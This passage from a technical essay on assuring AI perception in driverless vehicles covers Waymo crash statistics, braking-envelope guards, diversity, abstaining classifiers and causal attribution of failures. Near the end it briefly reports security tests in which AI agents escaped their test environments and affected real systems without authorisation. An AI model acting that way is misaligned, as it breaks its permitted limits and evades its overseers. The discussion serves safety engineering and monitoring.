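The correction needs a very accurate value of f. If the true value is 10^-4 and the engineers use 0.99 × 10^-4, an error of 1%, their corrected failure rate is about twice the true one. If they overestimate f by 1%, the corrected rate is below zero. To measure f to within 1%, they would need about 100 million encounters that they already know to be harmless.

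Having people review the 10,095 flagged encounters is more practical. If the reviewers confirm every real failure and wrongly uphold 1% of the false alarms, about 100 false reports remain alongside the 95 true ones, so the estimated failure rate is still about twice the true rate. The reviewers also don't see the five failures that the monitor missed. To find those, they would have to watch an average of 20 million unflagged encounters per failure.

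Teoh and colleagues made judgements of this kind themselves. At least two of the three had to agree on a verdict, and all three discussed the crashes without such agreement. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data and found them in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the "noes". Their verdicts were therefore loosely related to the signs of police involvement.

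The police records for human drivers have the opposite fault, because they miss crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. A fair comparison has to correct for the unreported crashes, and the correction is itself an estimate. People are least likely to overlook or dispute a death, but there is also the least data on deaths.

### Waymo's results

Waymo has published the largest record, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas up to June 2026. Its researchers compare this with all human driving of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary from place to place. Their human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

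The results include crashes in which the other driver was at fault. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone involved reports an injury, and as a serious one if the police record an incapacitating injury or a death.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
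| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

The counts in the top three rows are derived from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's own crashes but not uncertainty in the human rate, so they are somewhat too narrow. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.

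Waymo produced these figures itself, using methods its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. The study by Teoh and colleagues is a useful check because they chose their own criterion and took the human data from state and federal records, although they too had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. Their 68% reduction is a rate ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

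Some of the results are too uncertain to use. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. With more than five times the mileage, Waymo now counts nine cyclist crashes with injuries, where it would expect 65 at the human rate.

Insurance claims allow a comparison based on the judgments of insurers instead of police officers or researchers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25 million miles of driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population.

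Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the fleet is relatively good at intersections, but it may still crash more often overall. Tesla had driven only about 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, according to Electrek. At the human crash rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated, a fleet would have a 21% chance of no police-reported crash over that distance, so even a perfect record would be very weak evidence that Tesla's fleet is safer than human drivers.

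### Objections and replies

Critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some think the results mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are now, and that emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. The insurance study also compared Waymo's cars with the newest human-driven cars, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

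That accounts for the old cars better than for the distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Its results therefore can't show that its cars meet the UN's "competent and careful" standard. Teoh and colleagues similarly argue that a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't by itself make a deployment safe.

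They also accept that empty cars lower the injury rate, since nobody inside can be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as crashes with an injury. This seems a good answer to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. In June 2025, Waymo changed its website to concentrate on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). But it still publishes the minor crashes as downloads and lists the federal report behind each one, so outsiders can recount them. Even so, an overall crash rate, like the detector's average miss rate, can hide a dangerous weakness that affects few trips.

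Waymo also pools data from all its software releases. It says that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group, and that researchers do the same when they assess technologies such as emergency braking. These are fair reasons to pool data for a claim about past safety, but they don't establish that the next release will be as safe. For that, Waymo relies on separate assessments before each release.

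Waymo's record also covers a limited environment. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo's results are therefore weak evidence about how its own cars would perform in a new environment, and even weaker evidence about another manufacturer's shuttle.

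David Harkey, president of the IIHS, thinks current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. His colleagues read and classified the crash descriptions by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They want the regulator to require standard mileage reports and one clear record per crash.

### Deaths and injuries

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in 50 million miles of driving by Waymo's cars. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have a 33% chance of none. The absence of deaths is therefore almost no evidence that Waymo's cars prevent them.

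At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with half that rate would have about three, but the 95% interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which includes six. The fleet could therefore halve fatal crashes and still not have enough data to prove an improvement. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test deaths separately, and it groups them with serious injuries. The combined result is strong, but most of the 58 crashes expected at the human rate would be nonfatal. It supports a claim about deaths only if the cars prevent fatal crashes about as well as other serious ones.

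With so few deaths, how each one is counted matters a great deal. An Arizona newspaper report, *Data*, describes the one death in federal records of Waymo crashes between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove away. A count of fatal crashes regardless of fault includes this death, but a count of deaths that Waymo's cars caused would probably leave it out.

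Meyer's limit is even further away. Demonstrating it would take 1.842 billion miles without a death, and Waymo's whole record is about 15% of that distance. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, the full distance would take nine years, and the earlier miles would count only if no software update made them irrelevant.

The town's ten shuttles cover about 450,000 miles a year. If human drivers on its streets had the average rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, less than two years without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that the shuttles do better. Showing the same for fatal crashes, at the rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, would take about 300 years without one.

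## Guarding an AI component with parts that can be specified

No feasible amount of driving can show that the shuttle's detector is safe enough, and nobody can write down what it should output for every image. Engineers can partly avoid both problems by leaving the detector as it is and making safety depend on a *guard*, a separate and much simpler component that checks what the shuttle is about to do and overrides it if necessary. The guard's specification is short because it covers only when and how to intervene.

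The idea of guarding a component with parts that can be specified is older than machine learning and has many names. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* lists safety kernels, safety managers, safety bags and emergency layers.

### A braking envelope

Suppose, with invented numbers as before, that the engineers mount a laser scanner on the front of the shuttle. Ten times a second, it measures the distance d to the nearest object in the strip of road the shuttle is about to cover. A short hand-written program compares d with the distance the shuttle needs to stop from its current speed v:

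brake if d ≤ 0.2·v + v²/10 + 0.5

The first term is the distance the shuttle travels before the brakes act, allowing up to 0.1 seconds until the next scan and another 0.1 seconds for the program and brakes to respond. The second is the braking distance at 5 metres per second squared, and the last is a half-metre margin. The limit is 4 metres at the shuttle's top speed of 5 metres per second, and 2 metres at 3 metres per second. Together these limits form the *braking envelope*. The program doesn't need to classify the object as a woman, a dog or a bin.

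*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, lists five things that engineers should specify for every condition they monitor. For the shuttle, they might be:

| What to specify | The shuttle's guard |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The road is clear for as far as the shuttle needs to stop |
| Signal and update rate | Distance from the scanner, ten times a second, and speed from the wheels |
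| Threshold | The formula above |
| Response and deadline | Full braking within 0.1 seconds of the scan |
| Authority | The remote helper, who checks the cameras before releasing the brakes |

After braking, the shuttle stays stopped with its hazard lights on. This is a reasonable fallback for a slow vehicle, unless it is blocking an ambulance, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

If a woman steps out 8 metres ahead and the detector never finds her, the guard stops the shuttle half a metre short of her. If she steps out 3 metres ahead, the guard can't stop the shuttle in time, and it hits her at up to 8 km/h instead of 18. The specification has to include this limit. The planner must also allow for the guard. The planner takes 0.5 seconds to respond, so the guard will intervene as well unless the planner starts to respond when an object is more than 6.5 metres away.

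The program has only two inputs, distance and speed, so a computer can check every combination. There are about 2.5 million, with distances up to 50 metres in steps of a centimetre and speeds in steps of a centimetre per second. Turning laser points into a distance takes more code, but engineers can specify that too, because it is geometry.

Guards can also fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interruptions and too many alerts. If the scanner froze while the road was empty, the guard would not brake for anything that appeared later, so the program should treat a scan that is too old as an obstacle. The brakes should also work without the connection to the remote helper.

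### How much credit to give the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on assuring AI-based autonomous systems. In the *dependability* perspective, the safety claim rests on conventional parts around the AI, with little or no reliance on the AI itself. In the *trustworthiness* perspective, the aim is to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing and analysis. They see a spectrum between the two and work near the dependability end.

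The best argument for the dependability perspective is that, where testing isn't enough, engineers need to understand why a component works. Nobody understands a trained network that well, but engineers can understand a braking envelope. If a guard enforces that envelope, the safety claim needs only weak assumptions about the AI, which could be a network, a bought-in program of unknown origin or anything else. Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

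The trustworthiness perspective is strongest where no such simple rule exists. A guard prevents only the harms in its specification, and crashes take many forms. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at intersections. Better perception can find a hazard earlier and allow a gentler response. A guard can't provide a smooth trip, so the shuttle's reliability and availability depend on the detector even with a guard.

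Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this work but don't think it yet amounts to assurance. Methods that guarantee a network's robustness, meaning that small changes to an image won't change its output, have not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car, and a robust detector can still be wrong. For a claim such as "never touches a person", their guard-based argument seems better, provided that the guard can detect when a person is there.

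### The guard has to see

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this is the main difficulty for road vehicles. The shuttle's scanner can't distinguish a child from a drifting plastic bag, so the guard will sometimes brake hard for a bag. The guard also ignores a person at the kerb who is about to step out, because she isn't yet in the shuttle's path. If the engineers widen the strip to include the kerb, the shuttle will also stop for people who are just standing there. To do better, the guard would have to recognise people and predict their movements, which would again require AI.

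A guard that relies on the detector's list of objects, as some published designs that enforce safe-distance rules do, will miss any object the detector misses. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore don't count such a guard as assured, even if its own program is perfect.

Designers can sometimes change the task so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an autonomous shuttle bus, which could run on an isolated track. That would be safe, but the town wanted a shuttle through its centre. For vehicles that must share the road, Bloomfield and Rushby consider diversity, defence in depth, explanations and micro-ODDs.

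### How much diversity is worth

*Diversity* means giving the guard different sensors, software or training data, in the hope that it won't make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Suppose the AI acts hazardously once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion that calls for a safe response. If the guard fails independently and misses one hazardous act in 1,000, the system fails once in a million demands:

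1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 20% of the hazardous acts come from something neither can see, such as a child behind a parked van. The failure rate becomes:

0.2 × 1/1,000 + 0.8 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/5,000

The system now fails about 200 times as often. Improving the guard in the other 80% of cases would have almost no effect on the failure rate, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared cause.

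To keep the failure rate below two in a million, shared causes must account for no more than about 0.1% of hazardous acts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 hazardous acts without a joint failure, or three million demands. If every encounter with a pedestrian is a demand, the town's fleet would take about six years to reach that number. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers can establish modest confidence in independence, but see no feasible way to validate independence fully.

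The available measurements suggest that 20% may be optimistic when both parts are neural networks that process the same images. *Crafting ML components in safety critical systems* (Bondavalli, 2024) reported how often pairs of classifiers were wrong together. In one pair, two image classifiers built on different networks were wrong on 5.1% and 6.5% of images, averaged over three datasets. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.3% of images. Both were actually wrong on about 4%, so the second also failed on roughly four-fifths of the images that the first got wrong.

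Averaging over easy and hard datasets exaggerates the overlap, but not enough to explain this. Even if every error had been in one of the three datasets, independent errors within it would have coincided on only about 1% of all the images. Some pairs did better. On tabular data, two classifiers were wrong 10.4% and 2.9% of the time, and they were wrong together about 1% of the time.

Language models also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. On 500 calculation problems, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models for programming improved reliability by less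 than half as much as expected if their errors were independent. It also cites evidence that errors correlate more strongly as models become more capable. None of these studies concerns pedestrians, but they suggest that getting the second network from a different supplier is weak evidence of diversity.

A laser scanner and a camera probably share fewer weaknesses, because an unusual umbrella that confuses a network still reflects the laser's light. Heavy rain could impair both, and neither can detect what is behind a van. Engineers must decide what the system should do when the sensors disagree. In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, the car had cameras, radar and lidar, and first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software then kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and never established where she was heading.

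### Layers, explanations and micro-ODDs

Diverse AI can still be useful in a more modest role, as part of *defence in depth*. Nuclear power stations, for example, usually have an operational control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety, but shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system makes them rarer.

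For the shuttle, the middle layer could be a second camera with its own network, which slows the shuttle for anything that might be solid, without classifying it. If the detector alone would leave 100 dangerous situations a year to the braking guard, and the middle layer handles 60 of them, passengers would have 40 emergency stops a year instead of 100. The middle layer can share many of the detector's blind spots and still be useful, because the safety claim doesn't depend on it.

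A guard can check an AI's explanation of its decision. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an AI that refuses a loan and reports that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A conventional program can reject any refusal whose explanation breaks the bank's policy, however the AI reached its decision. The shuttle's planner could report that it isn't braking because the object ahead is flat, and the guard could check the object's height with the scanner. But this doesn't help when the detector misses a person entirely, because the planner then has no decision about her to explain.

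Bloomfield and Rushby also favour perception that predicts what the sensors should detect next and treats a large prediction error as a surprise. If a car vanishes from view, the system might infer that an undetected lorry is hiding it, and slow down. This could help when the detector finds a pedestrian and then loses them, but not when it never found them.

A *micro-ODD* is a small set of operating conditions with a guard designed for it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest radar and emergency braking for dense traffic, and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways. On the shuttle's loop, one micro-ODD could be a 60-metre stretch beside parked vans, where the guard limits the speed to 3 metres per second. If someone steps out 2.5 metres ahead, the shuttle stops half a metre short of them. At 5 metres per second it would hit them at up to 11 km/h. The lower speed adds eight seconds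 to the trip.

The system then needs a reliable way to select the right guard. This is easy for the shuttle because its route is fixed, so a beacon at each end of the stretch would be enough. A car that can go anywhere has to recognise its surroundings, which Bloomfield and Rushby think may be possible without AI. The design they find most attractive combines micro-ODD guards with diverse perception, but they also call for people to build and evaluate such systems, so the case for it still rests mainly on argument.

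### Classifiers that decline to answer

A guard can also check the AI component's output before the rest of the system uses it. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, add checks that withhold an answer when it looks doubtful. They aim to turn wrong answers into omissions, which the rest of the system can handle, for example by slowing down.

Some of their checks look at the input and reject data unlike the training data. Others look at the output and reject answers with low confidence, which works only as well as the confidence scores do. A "safety wrapper" combines both. If the original classifier is wrong with probability ε, and the checks catch wrong answers with probability φ_m and withhold correct ones with probability φ_c, then:

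remaining errors = ε − φ_m

omissions = φ_m + φ_c

Ideally, φ_m equals ε and φ_c is zero. Zoppi and colleagues tested the checks on data that included kinds of attack or fault missing from the training data:

| Task and classifier | Wrong before | Wrong after | Withheld | Withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, random forest | 12.33% | 2.25% | 24.45% | 41% |
| Network attacks, logistic regression | 24.47% | 1.70% | 62.12% | 37% |
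| Air and oil leaks, XGBoost | 12.57% | 0.13% | About 12.5% | 99% |

The last row is close to ideal. In the first row, the checks removed more than four-fifths of the errors, but the classifier gave no answer almost a quarter of the time, and most of the withheld answers were correct.

Suppose the shuttle's detector has to decide at each crossing whether the way is clear, and gets 10 in 1,000 decisions wrong. With the checks, it declines to decide 50 times in 1,000, including 8 of the 10 times it would have been wrong. That leaves two wrong decisions and 42 needless slowdowns. On a loop with twenty crossings, the shuttle would slow for a declined decision about once a trip, which the passengers would probably accept. At the 24% rate in the first row, it would do so almost five times a trip.

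The choice of check matters most for unfamiliar inputs. In Bondavalli's results on three tabular datasets, checking only the output confidence of a random forest caught at most 4% of unknown inputs, while checking the inputs caught 82% or more. A woman under an umbrella may be an unfamiliar input that a confidence check would miss, if the detector is confident that the crossing is empty. But the input checks are also trained classifiers, so engineers have to ask what they were trained on.

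When a classifier rejects an input, the system can pass it to a backup classifier. In *Fail‐Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) compared nine designs and preferred a chain of such backups where accuracy matters most, and input checks where the system can tolerate more omissions. However, a backup may confidently classify an input that the first classifier was right to reject. In Bondavalli's experiments on one set of food images, a chain rejected 12% of the unfamiliar images, while an input check rejected 86%.

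### What happens when the AI improves

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin (2022) proposes judging a guard by how much safety it adds, how much hazard remains and how much it reduces availability. A small loss of availability is easy to measure but can be misleading. In *LabGuard* (2026), monitors built from written laboratory rules supervised learned robot controllers in a simulator, and their intervention rates never exceeded 0.5%. But in the main tests, the monitoring layer also recorded the violations, so the counts could omit any it missed. Only a separate pouring test had an independent check.

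Measuring the safety gain once isn't enough either. It is tempting to measure the guard's *coverage*, the share of accidents it prevents, and reuse that figure each time someone retrains the AI:

accident rate = rate without the guard × (1 − coverage)

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether coverage stays the same. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions during training. The guard was a conventional program that detected obstacles with lidar and braked. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the guard, then replayed the runs with the guard able to brake in the last two seconds before each crash. The table compares two versions in heavier traffic.

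| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the guard | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the guard | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The fifth version had 26% fewer crashes without the guard, but 18% more with it. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the guard could have prevented, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the guard could not prevent. Predicting the fifth version's crash rate from the old coverage figure would have given 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all four traffic conditions, but the measured rate was 0.174.

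The guard still helped every version. These cars crashed far more often than any real product would, and the guard's false alarms could not cause crashes in the experiment. Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can occur.

The same thing could happen to the shuttle. Suppose the old detector leads to 100 dangerous situations a year. In 80 of them, someone is already standing in the road, and the guard stops the shuttle in time. In the other 20, someone steps out too close for the shuttle to stop, and is hit. Retraining the detector cuts the first kind from 80 to 10. Because the engineers trust the new detector more, they let the shuttle pass parked vans a little faster, which raises the second kind from 20 to 25. The number of dangerous situations falls from 100 to 35, but the number of people hit rises from 20 to 25.

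The guard's program hasn't changed, and the engineers' check of its 2.5 million combinations is still valid. But the guard's coverage has fallen from 80% to 29%, and the engineers can discover that only by testing the guard and the new detector together.

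## Tracing a system failure to the AI component

Retraining the shuttle's detector reduced the guard's coverage, although nobody had changed the guard. So when a shuttle hits someone, its engineers can't assume that the part to repair is the one they changed last or the one that uses AI. One of the challenges Meyer posed is *attribution*, which means determining whether, and how much, the AI component contributed to a system failure.

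Attribution differs from legal blame. A court asks who had a duty and broke it, and often has to divide all of the responsibility among the parties. In August 2025, for example, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla, whose Autopilot system was in use. An engineer can ask separately whether an attentive driver would have prevented the crash and whether better software would have. The answer may well be yes to both, so causal attributions don't have to add up to 100%.

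### Replaying the event

The basic method is a *counterfactual test*. Engineers replay the failure with a reference output in place of the AI component's actual output. If the failure no longer happens, the AI's output contributed to it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman steps out 8 metres ahead of a shuttle that has no guard. The detector misses her for eight frames, during which the shuttle travels 2 metres. Its brakes are worn and slow it at 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, so it needs another 6.7 metres to stop and hits her at about 7 km/h. In a replay with a detector that finds her in the first frame, the shuttle stops 1.3 metres short of her, so the late detection contributed to the collision.

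For this test, the engineers need logs of what the detector, planner and brakes did, all timestamped by the same clock. At 5 metres per second, a timing error of a tenth of a second puts the shuttle's estimated position off by half a metre.

The engineers also need an accurate replay, so they should first run the event unchanged. If the collision doesn't recur, the simulation is missing something that contributed to it. Even a good replay departs from the logs once they change the detector's output. The shuttle then brakes earlier, and the engineers can't tell from the logs whether the woman would have stopped, run or stepped back in response. They have to predict her reaction with their environment model, so any errors in that model carry over to the prediction.

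The reference output is the hardest thing to supply. No real detector finds a person the instant her shoe appears from behind a van, so the engineers have to decide how long a good detector would take. If the reference takes four frames, the shuttle stops 0.3 metres short of her and the test counts the detector as contributing to the collision, but if it takes six, the shuttle still hits her and the test does not. Choosing between four frames and six therefore means deciding what the detector should have done, which the missing specification left open. The engineers can at least make the choice visible by reporting that the shuttle avoids the collision with any reference that finds her within five frames.

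### Two causes of one collision

The worn brakes also contributed. With nominal brakes, the shuttle would have stopped a metre short of the woman despite the late detection. To compare the two causes, the engineers replay the event 100 times in each of four settings, slightly varying whatever the logs don't record exactly, such as the grip of the road.

| Detection | Brakes | Collisions in 100 replays |
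|---|---|---|
| As recorded | As recorded | 92 |
| Correct | As recorded | 15 |
| As recorded | Nominal | 10 |
| Correct | Nominal | 5 |

Correct detection prevents 77 of the 92 collisions (84%), and nominal braking prevents 82 (89%). The manufacturers of the detector and the brakes could each truthfully attribute most of the risk to the other's component. The two shares add up to 173% because most of these collisions need both defects, so either repair prevents them and the calculation counts them twice.

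The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players, avoids the double counting. The engineers make the substitutions one at a time, in every possible order, and give each factor the average reduction in risk that it brings:

detection = ½ · (0.92 − 0.15) + ½ · (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.41

braking = ½ · (0.92 − 0.10) + ½ · (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.46

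The shares now add up to 0.87, which is the reduction from making both substitutions. The remaining 0.05 belongs to neither factor.

The engineers shouldn't conclude that braking mattered more. The difference between the two shares equals the difference between the 15 and 10 collisions in the middle rows. Even if the true rates were equal, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The shares also depend on the list of factors. If the engineers added the shuttle's speed as a third factor, the other two shares would probably shrink. With ten factors, they would need to replay 1,024 combinations.

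Equal treatment of every order also hides from the engineers how many repairs it would take to prevent a collision. Suppose that in another collision the detector misses the woman for 14 frames and the brakes manage only 2 metres per second squared, and that either defect is enough to cause the collision. Neither correct detection alone nor nominal brakes alone would prevent it, so a test that substitutes one output at a time attributes the collision to neither defect. The Shapley value gives each defect half, as it would if the collision needed both. But if the collision needed both, the town could prevent it by repairing either one, whereas here it has to repair both.

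### Actual causation

Philosophers and computer scientists developed the theory of *actual causation* partly to deal with such cases. It describes an event with variables and equations for how they depend on each other. Let D be true if detection was late, B if the brakes were weak, and C if there was a collision. The equation is C = (D and B) if the collision requires both defects, and C = (D or B) if either is enough. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation, and the other equations then determine the variables that depend on it.

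Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two kinds of explanation for a failure. To reproduce the failure, engineers need a *sufficient explanation*, which is a smallest set of elements that still causes it when everything else is removed. To avoid the failure, they need a *necessary explanation*, which is a smallest set whose removal from the original event changes the outcome. "Smallest" means that no part of the set would have the same effect alone, so one failure can have several explanations of each kind.

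An element's *degree of responsibility* is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest necessary explanation that includes it. If there is no such explanation, its responsibility is zero. Applied to the shuttle's two defects, these definitions separate the cases that the Shapley value treats alike:

| | Collision needs both defects | Either defect is enough |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid the collision, repair | Either one | Both |
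| To reproduce it, bring back | Both | Either one |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | ½ each |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |

Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares of a total. A related paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026), also counts each part of an actual cause as a cause, so late detection and weak brakes can both be causes even when fixing only one of them would not have prevented the failure.

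Yaacov and colleagues tested their method on simulated cars that a neural network steers around obstacles. In their illustration, a car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore doesn't help, while removing 1 and 3 together does. (Removing obstacle 6 also prevents this crash, but that teaches the engineers nothing.)

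Trying every set of obstacles takes many simulation runs, so their program first removes obstacles at random, estimates each one's responsibility from the results, and then tries the most responsible ones. They ran it on 100 crashes on each of 15 tracks in two simulators. On one track with 18 obstacles, the program needed 76 runs instead of 301. On a track with 19 obstacles in the more realistic simulator, it needed 324 instead of 340, so the guidance saved few runs.

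Engineers can remove an obstacle without a reference output, so the method avoids that problem. However, the causes it finds are objects in the scene. It could show that a parked van and a hedge together led to the shuttle's collision, but because it treats the neural network as a black box, it can't show which part of the software to repair. Its measure of success is also narrow, because the outcome counts as changed whenever the original crash no longer happens, even if the car now hits a different obstacle.

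*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which introduced this use of sufficient explanations, also warns that engineers may derive incorrect explanations if they apply the theory unchanged to a system that acts over time. Earlier practical work had applied the theory to classifiers, which produce one answer for each input. A shuttle's detector, by contrast, influences its own later inputs, because the camera's view depends on whether the shuttle has braked.

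### Failures without a failed component

In the original collision, the detector took eight frames to find the woman and the brakes slowed the shuttle at 3 metres per second squared. If the requirements had allowed both, and half a second for the planner to respond, every component would have met its requirements. The shuttle would still have hit the woman, because it needed 8.7 metres to stop and she was 8 metres away.

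A replay with perfect detection avoids the collision, so the detector contributed to it. But the collision still happens in a replay with the slowest detection that the requirements allow. The fault therefore lies in the requirements, which together are not strict enough to prevent it. The engineers could prevent this collision by requiring either detection within five frames or braking of at least 3.6 metres per second squared. The choice depends on cost, not on the replay results.

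Pan and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. No single component appears to have failed. To keep engineers from looking only at the model, Pan and colleagues distinguish four levels at which an AI system can fail. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the shuttle.

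| Level | What goes wrong | Example on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | A model, data source or other part gives a wrong or late result | The detector overlooks a woman under an umbrella |
| Operational loop | The system skips a check, relies on old information or asks for help too late | The planner keeps using a frame from before the camera froze |
| Agentic conduct | The system's actions exceed its authority or break rules on safety, honesty or privacy | The shuttle carries on with its route after snow starts to fall |
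| Network and governance | Connected systems or the arrangements for overseeing them fail | One remote helper has to answer ten shuttles at once |

Failures of the operational loop and failures of conduct are easy to confuse. A failure of the operational loop means that the system didn't carry out its own checks and stopping rules. A failure of conduct means that it acted outside its permitted limits, whether or not the checks ran.

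One incident can involve several levels. Pan and colleagues point to recent security tests in which AI agents got out of their test environments. An agent found a way out (component), kept going past the intended boundary (loop) and affected real systems without authorisation (conduct), while the people running the test had weak oversight of it (governance). The levels are a useful checklist for an investigation, but engineers would still have to replay the incident, changing one thing at a time, to measure how much each level contributed.

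### Automated analysis of recordings

Investigators can spend days on a single collision, and simulated testing produces hundreds. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that analyses these collisions from recordings of the messages between a car's software modules. The study used Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator.

The program first discards the parts of a recording that had nothing to do with the accident. This removed 62% of the frames and kept 94% of the critical ones. It then looks for errors in a fixed order, moving to the next check only if it finds none. It checks whether the software wrongly ignored the other vehicle or mispredicted its path, then whether the software made a bad decision, such as overtaking at a junction, and then whether it planned an unsafe speed. If the plan was sound, the car must have failed to follow it, for example because it skidded.

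In one recording, the car overtook a vehicle at a junction because it had mispredicted the path of a second vehicle. When the prediction became correct, the car was travelling at 39 km/h less than 14 metres from the second vehicle. It decided to yield but no longer had room. The program reported a wrong prediction, a bad decision to overtake, unsafe speed and skidding.

It found causes of this kind in 103 of 110 accidents. Loss of control appeared in all 103, because every accident happened in simulated rain or snow. It may be a real cause, but it doesn't help engineers tell these accidents apart.

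For a harder test, Sun and colleagues put eight known faults into the driving software and collected 1,206 accidents. They counted the longest-lasting error in each accident as its main cause. The program was right about 96% of the accidents from prediction faults and 86% of those from planning faults. Most of its mistakes were on accidents involving several related errors, such as a reckless overtaking manoeuvre that also made the car skid. They acknowledge that inserted faults don't reflect the faults of real driving software.

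The program takes its reference output from the recording. It checks a prediction against where the other vehicle went a few seconds later. This neatly makes up for the missing specification, but it works only for components that predict something the recording later shows. The program has no category for perception errors. If the shuttle's detector misses the woman in every frame, her path won't appear anywhere in its output.

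Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, change the event instead of only examining it. Their program works in four steps:

- It replays the accident in a simulator.
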